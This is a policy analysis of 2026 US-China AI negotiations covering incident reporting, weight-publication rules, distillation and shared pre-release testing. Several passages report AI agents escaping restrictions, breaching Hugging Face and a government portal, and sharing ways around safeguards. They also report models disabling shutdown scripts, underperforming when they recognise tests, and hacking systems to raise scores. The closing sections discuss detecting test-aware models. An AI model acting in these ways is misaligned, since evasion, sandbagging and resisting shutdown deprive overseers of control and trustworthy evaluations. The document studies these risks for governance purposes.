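An equal duty to report would probably have produced mostly American reports in 2026. Nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. Earlier in the year, others had turned an abandoned German software wiki into a message board, where they posted about 18,000 times and shared ways around their restrictions. Khalid points out that neither incident involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. VOA reported that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

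None of these three incidents is publicly known to have hit a network in China, so a channel limited to cross-border attacks might have gone unused all year. But Beijing could have argued that it deserved a warning about the Hugging Face incident because, according to the Trivium China Podcast, roughly 70 percent of the derivative models on that platform are built on Chinese base models.

The number of reports would not show which country has more incidents. Suppose Washington sends eight reports in a year and Beijing sends one. American developers may have had eight incidents and Chinese developers one, or each country may have had eight, with Beijing reporting only one.

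There is some evidence for both explanations. American developers have more advanced chips and probably run more agents, which gives them more chances to lose control of one. They also publish more about safety than many of the Chinese developers in Concordia AI's count. But openness by American companies can't fully explain the known cases, because Hugging Face and the Australian government themselves announced that they had been breached. A foreign victim of a Chinese agent could have done the same, but no comparable case is publicly known. A victim inside China might well have kept quiet. American developers probably had a larger number of serious incidents in 2026, but nobody outside China can say how much larger.

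The two countries' companies also differ in how they offer their models. Anthropic could detect the 2025 spying campaign because the attackers used Claude through its service. A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights cannot see what people do with the model on their own computers. In November Bessent complained of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. Even an honest Chinese government might not know about many of those attacks. If each country had to report every incident involving its models, the country whose companies run their models themselves would therefore report more. A duty that covered only agents operated from a country's own territory would be fairer, but it would miss a Chinese model run in Brazil.

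Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at Trivium China, doubts that Beijing would be open after a major incident. She thinks China takes AI risk seriously, but its response to COVID-19 suggests that it would withhold information about what had happened, according to the summary of her argument published with the Trivium China Podcast. If she is right, the channel would carry reports of small Chinese accidents but fail in a large one.

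COVID-19 is only one precedent, and a private alert would be less embarrassing than a public admission. If a Chinese company's AI agent entered an American power grid, China would also have a reason to report it, because the United States might otherwise treat the intrusion as an attack by the Chinese state. That reason disappears if Chinese officials think nobody will trace the agent back to them, so they would be most tempted to stay silent when the origin of an attack is hard to prove.

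The United States would have secrets to protect too. Khalid cites a report that the National Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. If an agent escaped from a programme like that, American officials would be reluctant to explain it to Beijing. The channel will probably work best for private-company accidents that neither government minds admitting.

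### What would make reporting safe

The two governments could start by agreeing on reporting thresholds based on what an agent did rather than how capable its model is. They could require a call within hours if an agent shuts down an essential service in the other country, and a written notice within days if it only gains access to a network. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that agreed incident classes, contact points and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thinks the channel requires only that both countries recognise a shared vulnerability, not that they trust each other first.

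Each side would also want assurance that its reports will not be used against it. If Beijing reported that a Chinese developer's agent had broken into an American bank, the developer could expect Washington to consider sanctions or tighter chip controls, based on evidence Beijing had supplied. Current tensions discourage such reports. On 30 November three US agencies warned American companies that China's business environment had deteriorated, and Beijing called the warning a "malicious smearing", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

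Air safety offers a possible model. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not use those reports to punish them, although it can still act on evidence from other sources. Washington and Beijing could similarly agree not to use a prompt and honest report as grounds for sanctions, while remaining free to respond to what their own investigators found. The protection should not cover deliberate attacks, or a government could hack a rival and then report it as an accident. An American president could promise this protection for his own administration but could not bind Congress.

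Companies also need protection, since they have most of the facts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that he doubts the channel will be used effectively, and the two reporters note that private companies have no part in it so far. A developer will be slow to tell its own government about an escaped agent if it expects the details to reach a foreign competitor. Triolo thinks the channel could survive high tension, but only if both governments protect the sensitive information they receive.

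Even with these protections, silence could mean either that nothing had happened or that an incident had gone unreported. The governments could reduce this ambiguity by confirming in writing every three months that they know of no unreported incident above the threshold. A government could easily lie, but if the incident came out later, the other side could point to a specific false statement, which is harder to explain away than a failure to call. The two governments could also send test messages, as Washington and Moscow did every hour on their hotline, so that each would at least know someone was on duty at the other end.

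## Keeping powerful models from non-state actors

The alert channel would help after something has gone wrong. Bessent's first idea for the talks, in May 2026, was to prevent harm by keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. No text of such an agreement is public. Such a rule would affect the two countries' industries very differently because leading Chinese developers mostly publish their models' weights.

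### The protocol Bessent described

Bessent told CNBC in Beijing on 14 May that "we're gonna set up a protocol". It would deal with best practices and make sure that non-state actors "don't get a hold of these models", according to Avcioglu's *US can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Some reports described the protocol as already in place. The Greek news site Insider wrote that Beijing and Washington had signed a protocol on AI, even though it also quoted Bessent's promise to set one up. The Council on Foreign Relations was more careful, writing in *Trump Wraps China Visit* that the two countries "will" do so.

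Official records don't support the claim of a signed pact, and the protocol probably never became a document. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit is detailed enough to cover the listing of American beef plants, but it doesn't mention AI. The Chinese foreign ministry announced only a dialogue. Ten days after the summit, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) noted that neither side had fully disclosed the arrangements or the agenda. Bessent still counted the talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. ChinaTechNews reported that by November he was describing the dialogue as covering testing practices, human judgement and the alert channel.

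The term "non-state actors" would have needed a clearer definition, because it literally includes every private company, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. Bessent evidently meant criminals and terrorists, but the broader meaning matters because the US government also accuses Chinese companies of taking capabilities from American models.

The two sides would also have had to agree on who writes the rules. Bessent said the United States would put "US best practices, US values" into the models and then "roll those out to the world", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. The same day, Cai Cuihong, who helps run an AI governance centre at Fudan University, wrote that China would not let itself be folded into compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She also warned against using AI security as an all-purpose reason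 to treat open-source models as a threat, which a strict protocol might come close to doing.

### Why both governments fear misuse

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview prompted Bessent's concern by exposing serious flaws in widely used software. AsiaOne reported in May that banks and other companies were making urgent repairs, and that the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks on theirs. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists could use such a model to disrupt markets. Anthropic initially offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

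Chinese experts have the same fear. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University counts the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors among the most pressing AI risks. But Chinese officials also worry that Mythos could exploit weaknesses in Chinese software and that the US government might use it against Chinese interests, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360, has said that China needs its own equivalent of Mythos.

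American officials worried that military intelligence services in China and Russia would misuse American models. Bessent's protocol would have addressed neither government's fear of the other. Fudan University's analysis points out that the protocol's focus on non-state actors shifted the subject from the two countries' rivalry to an enemy they share. That makes a protocol easier to accept, but each government would still be guarding against the other.

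Withholding a dangerous model from criminals also works only for a while. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap holds and Chinese developers keep publishing their models, a criminal who cannot get an American model has to wait about half a year to download a Chinese one of similar ability for free. Banks and software companies can use those months to repair their systems. The true delay may be longer, because the estimate is based on tests and a real attack also takes skill and patience.

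### A ban on publishing weights

China and the United States could adopt identically worded rules forbidding their developers to publish the weights of any model that can find and exploit serious flaws in common software without expert help.

An American developer reaches that level first. It sells access through its own servers and never planned to publish the weights, so it changes nothing and loses no customers. Some months later, a Chinese developer reaches the same level. It had planned to publish its weights, as it did with earlier models, but now has to sell access instead.

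The Chinese developer then needs enough chips to run the model for its users, many of whom would otherwise have run it on their own hardware. US export controls make those chips scarce. Some foreign customers will leave because they don't want to send their data to a Chinese company. Airbnb, for instance, had reassured Congress that American providers ran the Chinese models it used. The developer could license such providers to run the model privately, but each would hold a copy that someone could steal.

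A follower that can no longer give its models away also loses its main selling point, and has to persuade customers to pay for models weaker than the leader's. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* credits open release with making Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao popular worldwide, although they were about seven months behind American models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls openness China's "secret sauce" and says Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing their models but gained trust, users and a recognised name.

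The ban would also hurt the United States, because American start-ups that build on free Chinese models would have to pay more. Washington also wants more open American models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes an American response that combines technical defences, bans on government purchases such as the one on DeepSeek, and support for domestic open-weight developers. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Nvidia is working with AI developers to make open models more widely available. If these efforts succeed, a ban on publication will bind the two countries more equally, and Washington will have less reason to propose one.

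### Securing weights and screening users

If the rule instead required developers to protect their weights from theft and check who uses their most capable models, the burden would shift mostly to companies that sell access. They would have to guard their data centres, verify customers and turn some away.

In June, the Trump administration ordered that foreign nationals have no access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. The administration lifted the controls on Fable after the company added safeguards, but in July only some "trusted" American organisations could use Mythos. A protocol against criminals would presumably require identity checks rather than nationality checks, and companies could prepare for them, though checking millions of users would still be a lot of work.

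A Chinese developer that publishes its weights would have almost nothing to do under the same rule. It would not need to protect public weights from theft, and it could not screen people who copy them from one another. If the rule exempts published models, a criminal can legally download the kind of model that an American company must keep from him. If the rule covers them, it effectively bans open weights, because no developer can publish weights and still comply.

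A compromise would be to delay publication while defenders make repairs. Negotiators would have to choose when the delay starts. If developers could publish weights six months after the first model anywhere reached the dangerous level, a Chinese model that got there four months after the leader would wait two months, and one that got there seven months after the leader wouldn't wait at all. If every developer had to wait six months from the day its own model reached the level, those Chinese models would be published ten and thirteen months after the leader reached it. The first rule gives defenders the same six months but delays the follower much less.

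Defenders benefit from a delay only if they can use a model of that strength to look for flaws. American banks could do so with Mythos but Chinese banks could not, so Beijing would be holding back its own developers while Chinese companies waited for protection. Beijing would probably ask for some access to the American model in return, perhaps reports on the flaws the model had found, but Washington's June order went in the opposite direction.

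### Beijing's own limits

China has been considering limits on its best models even without an agreement with the United States. By early July, Ministry of Commerce officials had been talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai for about a month about limiting overseas access to their models. The discussions covered both closed and open-weight models, including some unreleased ones, though the limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as offences under the national security law.

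In May, Chinese legal experts had suggested a tiered scheme in a discussion summarised by a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, while more advanced ones would need a security review. The state would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. Restricting a model to domestic use could not work if its weights were open, since anyone in China could send the file abroad.

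These plans compete with Beijing's aim of spreading its open-source models. On 17 July Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that China would promote them around the world. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) describes a government that wants both to keep its most valuable technology under control and to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of the most capable models. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that non-state actors or malicious entities could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The warning was similar to what Bessent said in May, although the commerce ministry had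 spent the summer denouncing American restrictions.

According to ChinaTalk, a large model would need an export licence if it passed any one of three thresholds.

| Threshold in the draft | Chinese models above it in October 2026 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) in training | No released model; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ | Understates models that use only some of their parameters at a time |
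| 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0 | A developer can build a slightly smaller model |
| Among the world's top ten on some measure | Depends on the ranking | Rankings disagree, and heavy use alone could bring in a weaker model |

The first two rows show how much the choice of threshold would matter in a joint rule. In October, a ban on publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have affected no released Chinese model, while a threshold of two trillion parameters would have covered four. This is because developers with few chips often build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each task, and training these takes far less computing power than their size suggests. The name of one of the four, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion, about 4 percent, in use at a time. Neither threshold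 measures whether a model can help someone carry out an attack, which was the subject of Bessent's protocol.

As drafted, the controls would do little to keep weights away from criminals. They exempt open-source technology that is already public, and the ministry promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports of open-source AI. The ministries also introduced a temporary registration requirement that took effect immediately, but registration does not stop criminals from downloading an openly released model. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a report by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them overseas.

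ChinaTalk lists the frontier-model controls among those that seem mainly meant to protect intellectual property, and the exemptions support that interpretation. The draft also exempts access through apps and websites, even to restricted models. That would make sense whether the aim is to protect intellectual property or to keep models from non-state actors, because users of an online service never receive the weights and the provider can watch for misuse.

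The draft does give Beijing the means to impose a real limit. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of open models now but is making clear that it can. According to The News International, Scott Singer thinks Beijing will sooner or later have to accept that certain models are dangerous. If it does and starts refusing licences, China would give up much less by agreeing to a joint ban on publishing such models, since its developers would already be barred from publishing them. Beijing might still prefer to decide alone so that it could relax the controls whenever they hurt its companies. Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November, and no final version appears to be public yet.

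### The distillation dispute

*Distillation* is training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, such as its answers to questions or demonstrations of tasks. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these examples to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters found the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

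The practice is common and not illegal in itself. But OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms are similar. American officials say they object to large-scale covert extraction, which they regard as intellectual property theft.

Before the May summit, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign actors, mainly based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. In the same memorandum, NSTM-4, "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models", the office called for agencies and AI companies to share more intelligence and coordinate their defences. In July the office's head, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, according to Business Standard's *US 'forced labour' tariffs unjustified,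 amount to protectionism*. Moonshot denied this and credited changes to the model's architecture.

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made the broadest accusation on 8 September. Their joint advisory said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had systematically extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). That month Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised efforts by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai). VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had linked part of a similar effort to people associated with Moonshot.

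The companies have the account records, so they are best placed to know, but they also compete with the firms they accuse. Kratsios's claim depends on information that outsiders cannot examine. The Reuters documents are independent evidence that Chinese researchers and companies distil American models and often say so in print. They don't show that any particular company ran a covert campaign, and collecting 5,000 answers is a small project. Large-scale extraction seems likely, given how many agencies and companies report it, but even people in the industry disagree about how much it contributed to Chinese progress.

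The Chinese commerce ministry replied to the advisory the next day. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said that American companies had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. It accused the United States of using state power to protect a monopoly, and American AI companies of abusing their market position by putting overly broad geographic restrictions and other unfair terms in their user agreements. On this view, banning distillation would be an unfair trade practice presented as a security measure.

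The charge of double standards is only partly convincing, because a developer that publishes its weights usually invites others to build on them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid the use they complain about. The ministry's objection to geographic restrictions is stronger, since a rule that shuts out everyone in a country, whatever they want to do with the model, goes well beyond stopping theft.

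In private the Chinese position was softer. When US Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

### What the dispute does to a deal on access

A company that checks users to keep out criminals can use the same checks to keep out Chinese competitors. In March Anthropic added code to its programming tool Claude Code to identify users in China and people with ties to Chinese AI developers, according to The News International. The company said it had added the code to combat distillation and would remove it. Alibaba banned its employees from using the tool as of 10 July. If Washington proposed that both countries screen the users of powerful models, Beijing would have reason to suspect that Chinese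 developers were the real target.

Washington has a reason to want the same agreement to cover distillation. Suppose an American company keeps a model with strong hacking skills away from the public, but a Chinese developer uses a false account to collect thousands of its answers, trains its own model on them and publishes the weights. Criminals could then download a model with some of the skills the American company withheld. The copy would be weaker, because distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, but perhaps still good enough to attack a poorly defended hospital.

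Sanctions could make bargaining harder. On 23 July Bessent wrote that they were "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. He also mentioned the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. By mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese developer on the list over distillation, according to Zhou. But on 19 October it sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of trade secrets about Google's AI, Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports. That case is separate, but the Chinese commerce ministry included it in a list of grievances on 1 December, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

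The talks have continued despite the quarrel. China's commerce ministry said in its September reply that the country was ready to discuss AI risks on the basis of equality, but threatened firm countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Eleven days later, He Lifeng met Bessent in New York.

The two governments could write separate rules, one against supplying models to criminals and another against covert extraction. The second has become more plausible because Beijing now has AI secrets of its own to protect. In October its commerce ministry drafted measures against foreigners who infringe Chinese trade secrets, and Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. A ban on covert extraction that was worded the same for both countries would still protect mostly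 American models at first, since developers can learn from a model with freely available weights without using a false account. It would protect more Chinese models if Beijing stopped its developers from publishing the weights of their best ones.

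## Shared tests before a model is released

Any rule about who may have a powerful model requires a way to tell which models are dangerous. On 10 November 2026, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", The Straits Times reported.

If the two governments only exchange methods, each explains how it tests models, but neither has to change what it does. If they adopt the same tests, they can compare results, but either could still allow the release of a model that does badly. Only a common pass mark would stop a failing model from being released in either country. Bessent has spoken publicly only of exchanging methods, which would not limit either country's frontier models.

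### What China requires now

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that some of these companies must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. Regulators may also inspect their training data and algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs the filing system, which Asia Society describes as the main clearance mechanism for generative AI.

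China's security assessment mostly concerns the content of a model's answers. In 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, told providers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of them. China therefore already has a pass mark, but a model could meet it and still be able to hack into a bank's computer systems. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, thinks Beijing could easily adapt the assessment to safety risks.

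On 14 September 2026, TC260 dealt with those risks more directly in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. The preface warns of AI that improves itself, and the list of risks includes models that deceive evaluators or hide what they can do. The committee cites reports of a model that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that deliberately did worse when they recognised a test. It also describes models that broke into real systems to raise their test scores, which sounds like the attack on Hugging Face, although the committee names no company.

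The framework is guidance, so a developer that ignored it would break no law. Zhao notes that it asks developers to check safety during training but gives outside evaluators no legal right to follow that work. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, says in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. Ignoring it could therefore displease the officials who approve a developer's products.

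China is tightening its rules on AI agents. In May the CAC and two other agencies told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

The existing system has a large gap. The Interim Measures may not cover publishing a model's weights, because that may not count as providing a service to the public, and they do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

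### What the United States requires now

No US federal law requires a developer to test a frontier model before releasing it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. National security agencies, working with CAISI, would measure the model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark.

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to stop them from hacking other systems. They also agreed to have an internal team check these controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assess them independently, and a board committee oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that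 the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so each company could pass a different test.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But the signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

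Officials and companies met again on 3 December to set deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have had a board committee review their compliance, though missing any of these deadlines would not break the law.

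State laws are binding but mostly require disclosure. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, but neither law requires a model to pass a test.

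California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level that no released Chinese model had reached in ChinaTalk's October count. The law may not last. Lautier recalls in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

In June, the administration used export law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models, the toughest American restriction so far. MacCarthy calls the result a de facto licensing regime. The ban shows that Washington can restrict a model when it wants to, but the companies had no published standard to meet beforehand.

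### Does China have "no guardrails"?

China's government has more formal control than the US government over a public chatbot before its launch. Trump's remark to CBS that China has no guardrails is therefore wrong as a description of the law.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Government clearance before launch | Required for many public services | Not generally required; voluntary access of up to 30 days |
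| Main subject of binding rules | Content, training data and labelling | Disclosure and incident reports, under state laws |
| Tests for catastrophic risks | Guidance, with a binding standard for agents in preparation | Voluntary, under the June order and the Accord |
| Power to stop a release | CAC, for public services in mainland China | No general power; export controls used against one company |
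| Main gap | Published weights and models used only in-house | No common test and no federal penalty |

Trump's claim would be easier to defend if it were only that no published Chinese rule requires a frontier model to pass a test for hacking or for help with biological weapons. No American rule does either, so this gives Washington little reason to fear that it alone is holding back. American companies probably do more of this testing, judging by Concordia AI's count of Chinese safety reports, though they are not legally required to.

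Chinese officials also describe their own system favorably. Guo Jiakun said in September that Beijing had been improving its laws and rules to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The framework released the day before takes the dangers seriously, but its provisions on them are the non-binding part.

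### MacCarthy's proposal

In July, MacCarthy published the most developed plan for common tests. He fears that each country will ban the other's models on security grounds. American companies would then lose Chinese models that many of them use, and Chinese researchers would lose the American models they reach through proxies abroad.

His alternative is a review before release in three areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. A neutral technical body would write the standards. Authorised auditors would test each model against them and issue a certificate. The scheme would cover every AI model, including Chinese open-weight ones.

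A Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights may have no office in America for a regulator to visit. MacCarthy would therefore require the companies that distribute models, such as cloud providers, GitHub and Hugging Face, to check that a foreign open model has an American safety certificate before hosting it. China could set up a similar scheme or rely on the American one.

This gives Washington leverage over developers who want American customers. Airbnb and DoorDash are unlikely to fetch an uncertified model from an obscure server. Criminals would, and they could still get the file from a Chinese platform or from anyone who had a copy. Platforms would also have to decide whether every altered copy of a certified model needs a new certificate. Requiring one could leave auditors with thousands of small variants to check, but without that requirement someone could certify a harmless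 version and then train it to carry out attacks.

The proposal would limit the two countries unevenly. The hosting rule affects foreign open-weight models, while leading American companies sell access to closed models through their own services. MacCarthy wants these closed models tested too, but Congress would probably have to require it. Without such a law, Chinese models would need a certificate to reach American users but American models would not.

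Beijing would also ask who appoints the neutral body. In May, Bessent planned to spread American practices and values, and he doubted that the talks would be happening if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. TC260's framework lists export controls among AI security risks because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. The two sides could agree on a test for hacking more easily than on a full list of what makes AI unsafe.

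### A simulated network attack

Suppose testers build a copy of a small power company's network, with 20 computers and no internet connection. An AI agent starts with one office worker's password and has to reach the server that controls the substations. This takes ten steps, including finding a carelessly stored password and taking over an administrator's account. The agent gets the same tools and amount of compute in every run. The testers count the steps it completes and how often it reaches the server.

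An agent can fail a task once and succeed the next time, so the test result depends on the number of runs. Suppose an agent passes if it succeeds at the task in fewer than 5 percent of runs. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 5 percent has a 36 percent chance of failing all 20 runs (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Testers would need 59 runs without a success to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 5 percent. If American testers did 59 runs and Chinese testers did 20, they would be applying different standards even with the same pass mark.

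Even 5 percent may be too lenient. An attacker who can try 20 times has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once if nobody notices the failed attempts. A real power company might notice them, so the testers should say whether anyone is defending the test network.

How the tests treat safeguards could decide which country's models pass. In an invented example, an American company sells access to a closed model and blocks suspicious requests. A Chinese company has trained its open-weight model to refuse such requests, but a user can remove that training.

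| How the testers treat safeguards | American closed model | Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test each model as supplied | 1% success: passes | 2% success: passes |
| Remove all safeguards | 12% success: fails | 9% success: fails |
| Remove only what an outside attacker could remove | 1% success: passes | 9% success: fails |

The method in the last row gives the best estimate of the danger from outsiders. It is also the hardest for Beijing to accept, since the more capable American model passes and the weaker Chinese one fails. An American negotiator could truthfully say that both had taken the same test. (The American result would also change if someone stole the weights.)

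If testers removed all safeguards, the burden would depend more on how close the two countries' models are in capability. Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that top Chinese models were about 3 percent behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). With a gap that small, a common pass mark would stop both countries' models at nearly the same time. However, the gap in hacking ability can be larger than the gap in general scores.

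### What they could share, and who would run it

A detailed account of a successful simulated attack also shows how to carry out a real one, so the two sides would have to separate the design of the test from its contents.

| Part of the test | Share it with the rival? |
|---|---|
| Number of computers, steps and runs | Yes |
| Scoring rules and limits on compute | Yes |
| Methods for keeping the agent inside the test network | Mostly, leaving out unrepaired flaws |
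| Overall results for a released model | Yes |
| Software flaws built into the network | Only old flaws that owners have already repaired |
| Instructions and tools that make the agent attack better | No |
| Full logs of successful attacks | No |

The instructions and tools are more sensitive than they look. If American testers found a way to prompt an agent that raised its average from three completed steps to eight, Chinese military hackers could use the same method on a real network. Withholding the method is also risky, because Chinese testers with weaker methods might score a dangerous model as harmless and let its developer publish it.

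Each country could build its own network from a shared description and keep the details secret, which would also stop developers from training their models on the answers. To check that the two networks are equally hard, each side could test the same open-weight model on its own network. If the model averaged six steps on the American network and four on the Chinese one, the Chinese test would be harder and engineers would need to adjust it. They would have to repeat the comparison as models improve, since two networks can be equally hard for a weak agent but not for a strong one.

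CAISI is the obvious American tester, but China has no exact counterpart. Asia Society notes that the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of institutions that does no testing itself, although several members do. One of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has published a framework for managing frontier risks. Another, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which would make working with it awkward.

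If each country tested its own models and swapped results, Washington could check more of Beijing's results than Beijing could check of Washington's. American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model and repeat the test, but Chinese testers cannot download Claude or GPT, and American companies don't officially serve users in China. Chinese researchers have argued that they need access to a system to assess it, but officials in Washington can easily interpret that as a request for American technology.

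A third country could test both countries' models. The UK AI Security Institute already examines Chinese and American models. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of one of the institute's test environments. Britain is a close American ally, so Beijing might want a tester from another country, perhaps Singapore.

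### Would shared tests leak secrets?

The US government keeps its hacking benchmark classified because the thresholds could reveal what American cyber forces can do and what they fear. Since officials won't show the benchmark to the public, they are very unlikely to share it with China. A simulated network containing old, patched flaws would avoid most of this problem, but it is a less realistic test of what a model could do to a modern system.

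The US nuclear security agency and Anthropic developed software that recognises dangerous nuclear questions, and they are sharing the method with other developers through an industry group. This is a partial precedent for sharing methods with China, since the developers in that group are not American rivals in the way China is. Still, it suggests that experts can explain how a safeguard works without publishing the classified knowledge they used to build it.

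Asia Society thinks nuclear and biological dangers may be easier to discuss than cyber attacks. Neither government wants other countries or groups to gain nuclear or biological weapons, whereas each suspects the other of hacking it. Biological tests could be dangerous if leaked, because a list of the questions that matter most for making a pathogen would help someone make one. The two sides could keep the questions private and exchange results by broad category, such as whether a model helped a non-expert plan laboratory work.

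### Models that recognise a test

A shared test result could be worthless if a model behaves well only when someone is testing it. In 2015, American regulators exposed software in Volkswagen's diesel engines that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test ended. A developer could likewise train a model to do badly on the simulated power network. The model might also learn to do this without anyone intending it, as in the cases TC260 describes.

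A pass mark gives a company more reason to cheat. Unlike on an ordinary benchmark, the company wants a low score, because that gets it permission to release the model. A company that only exchanges methods has no such incentive, which is a good argument for starting with that.

To guard against a model hiding its abilities, testers can change the network without notice and disguise the test as ordinary work. They can also briefly train the model on similar tasks, since a jump in its score would suggest a hidden ability. A model that solves the hard steps but repeatedly fails the easy ones is also suspicious. None of these methods is certain to work, so the two governments would need to treat a pass as evidence rather than proof of safety and keep watching the model after release.

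At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said Chinese and American experts could exchange ways of testing models that behave differently under evaluation, China Daily reported. He said they could do this without either country first accepting binding limits. He also asked how to build test environments that keep the models contained.

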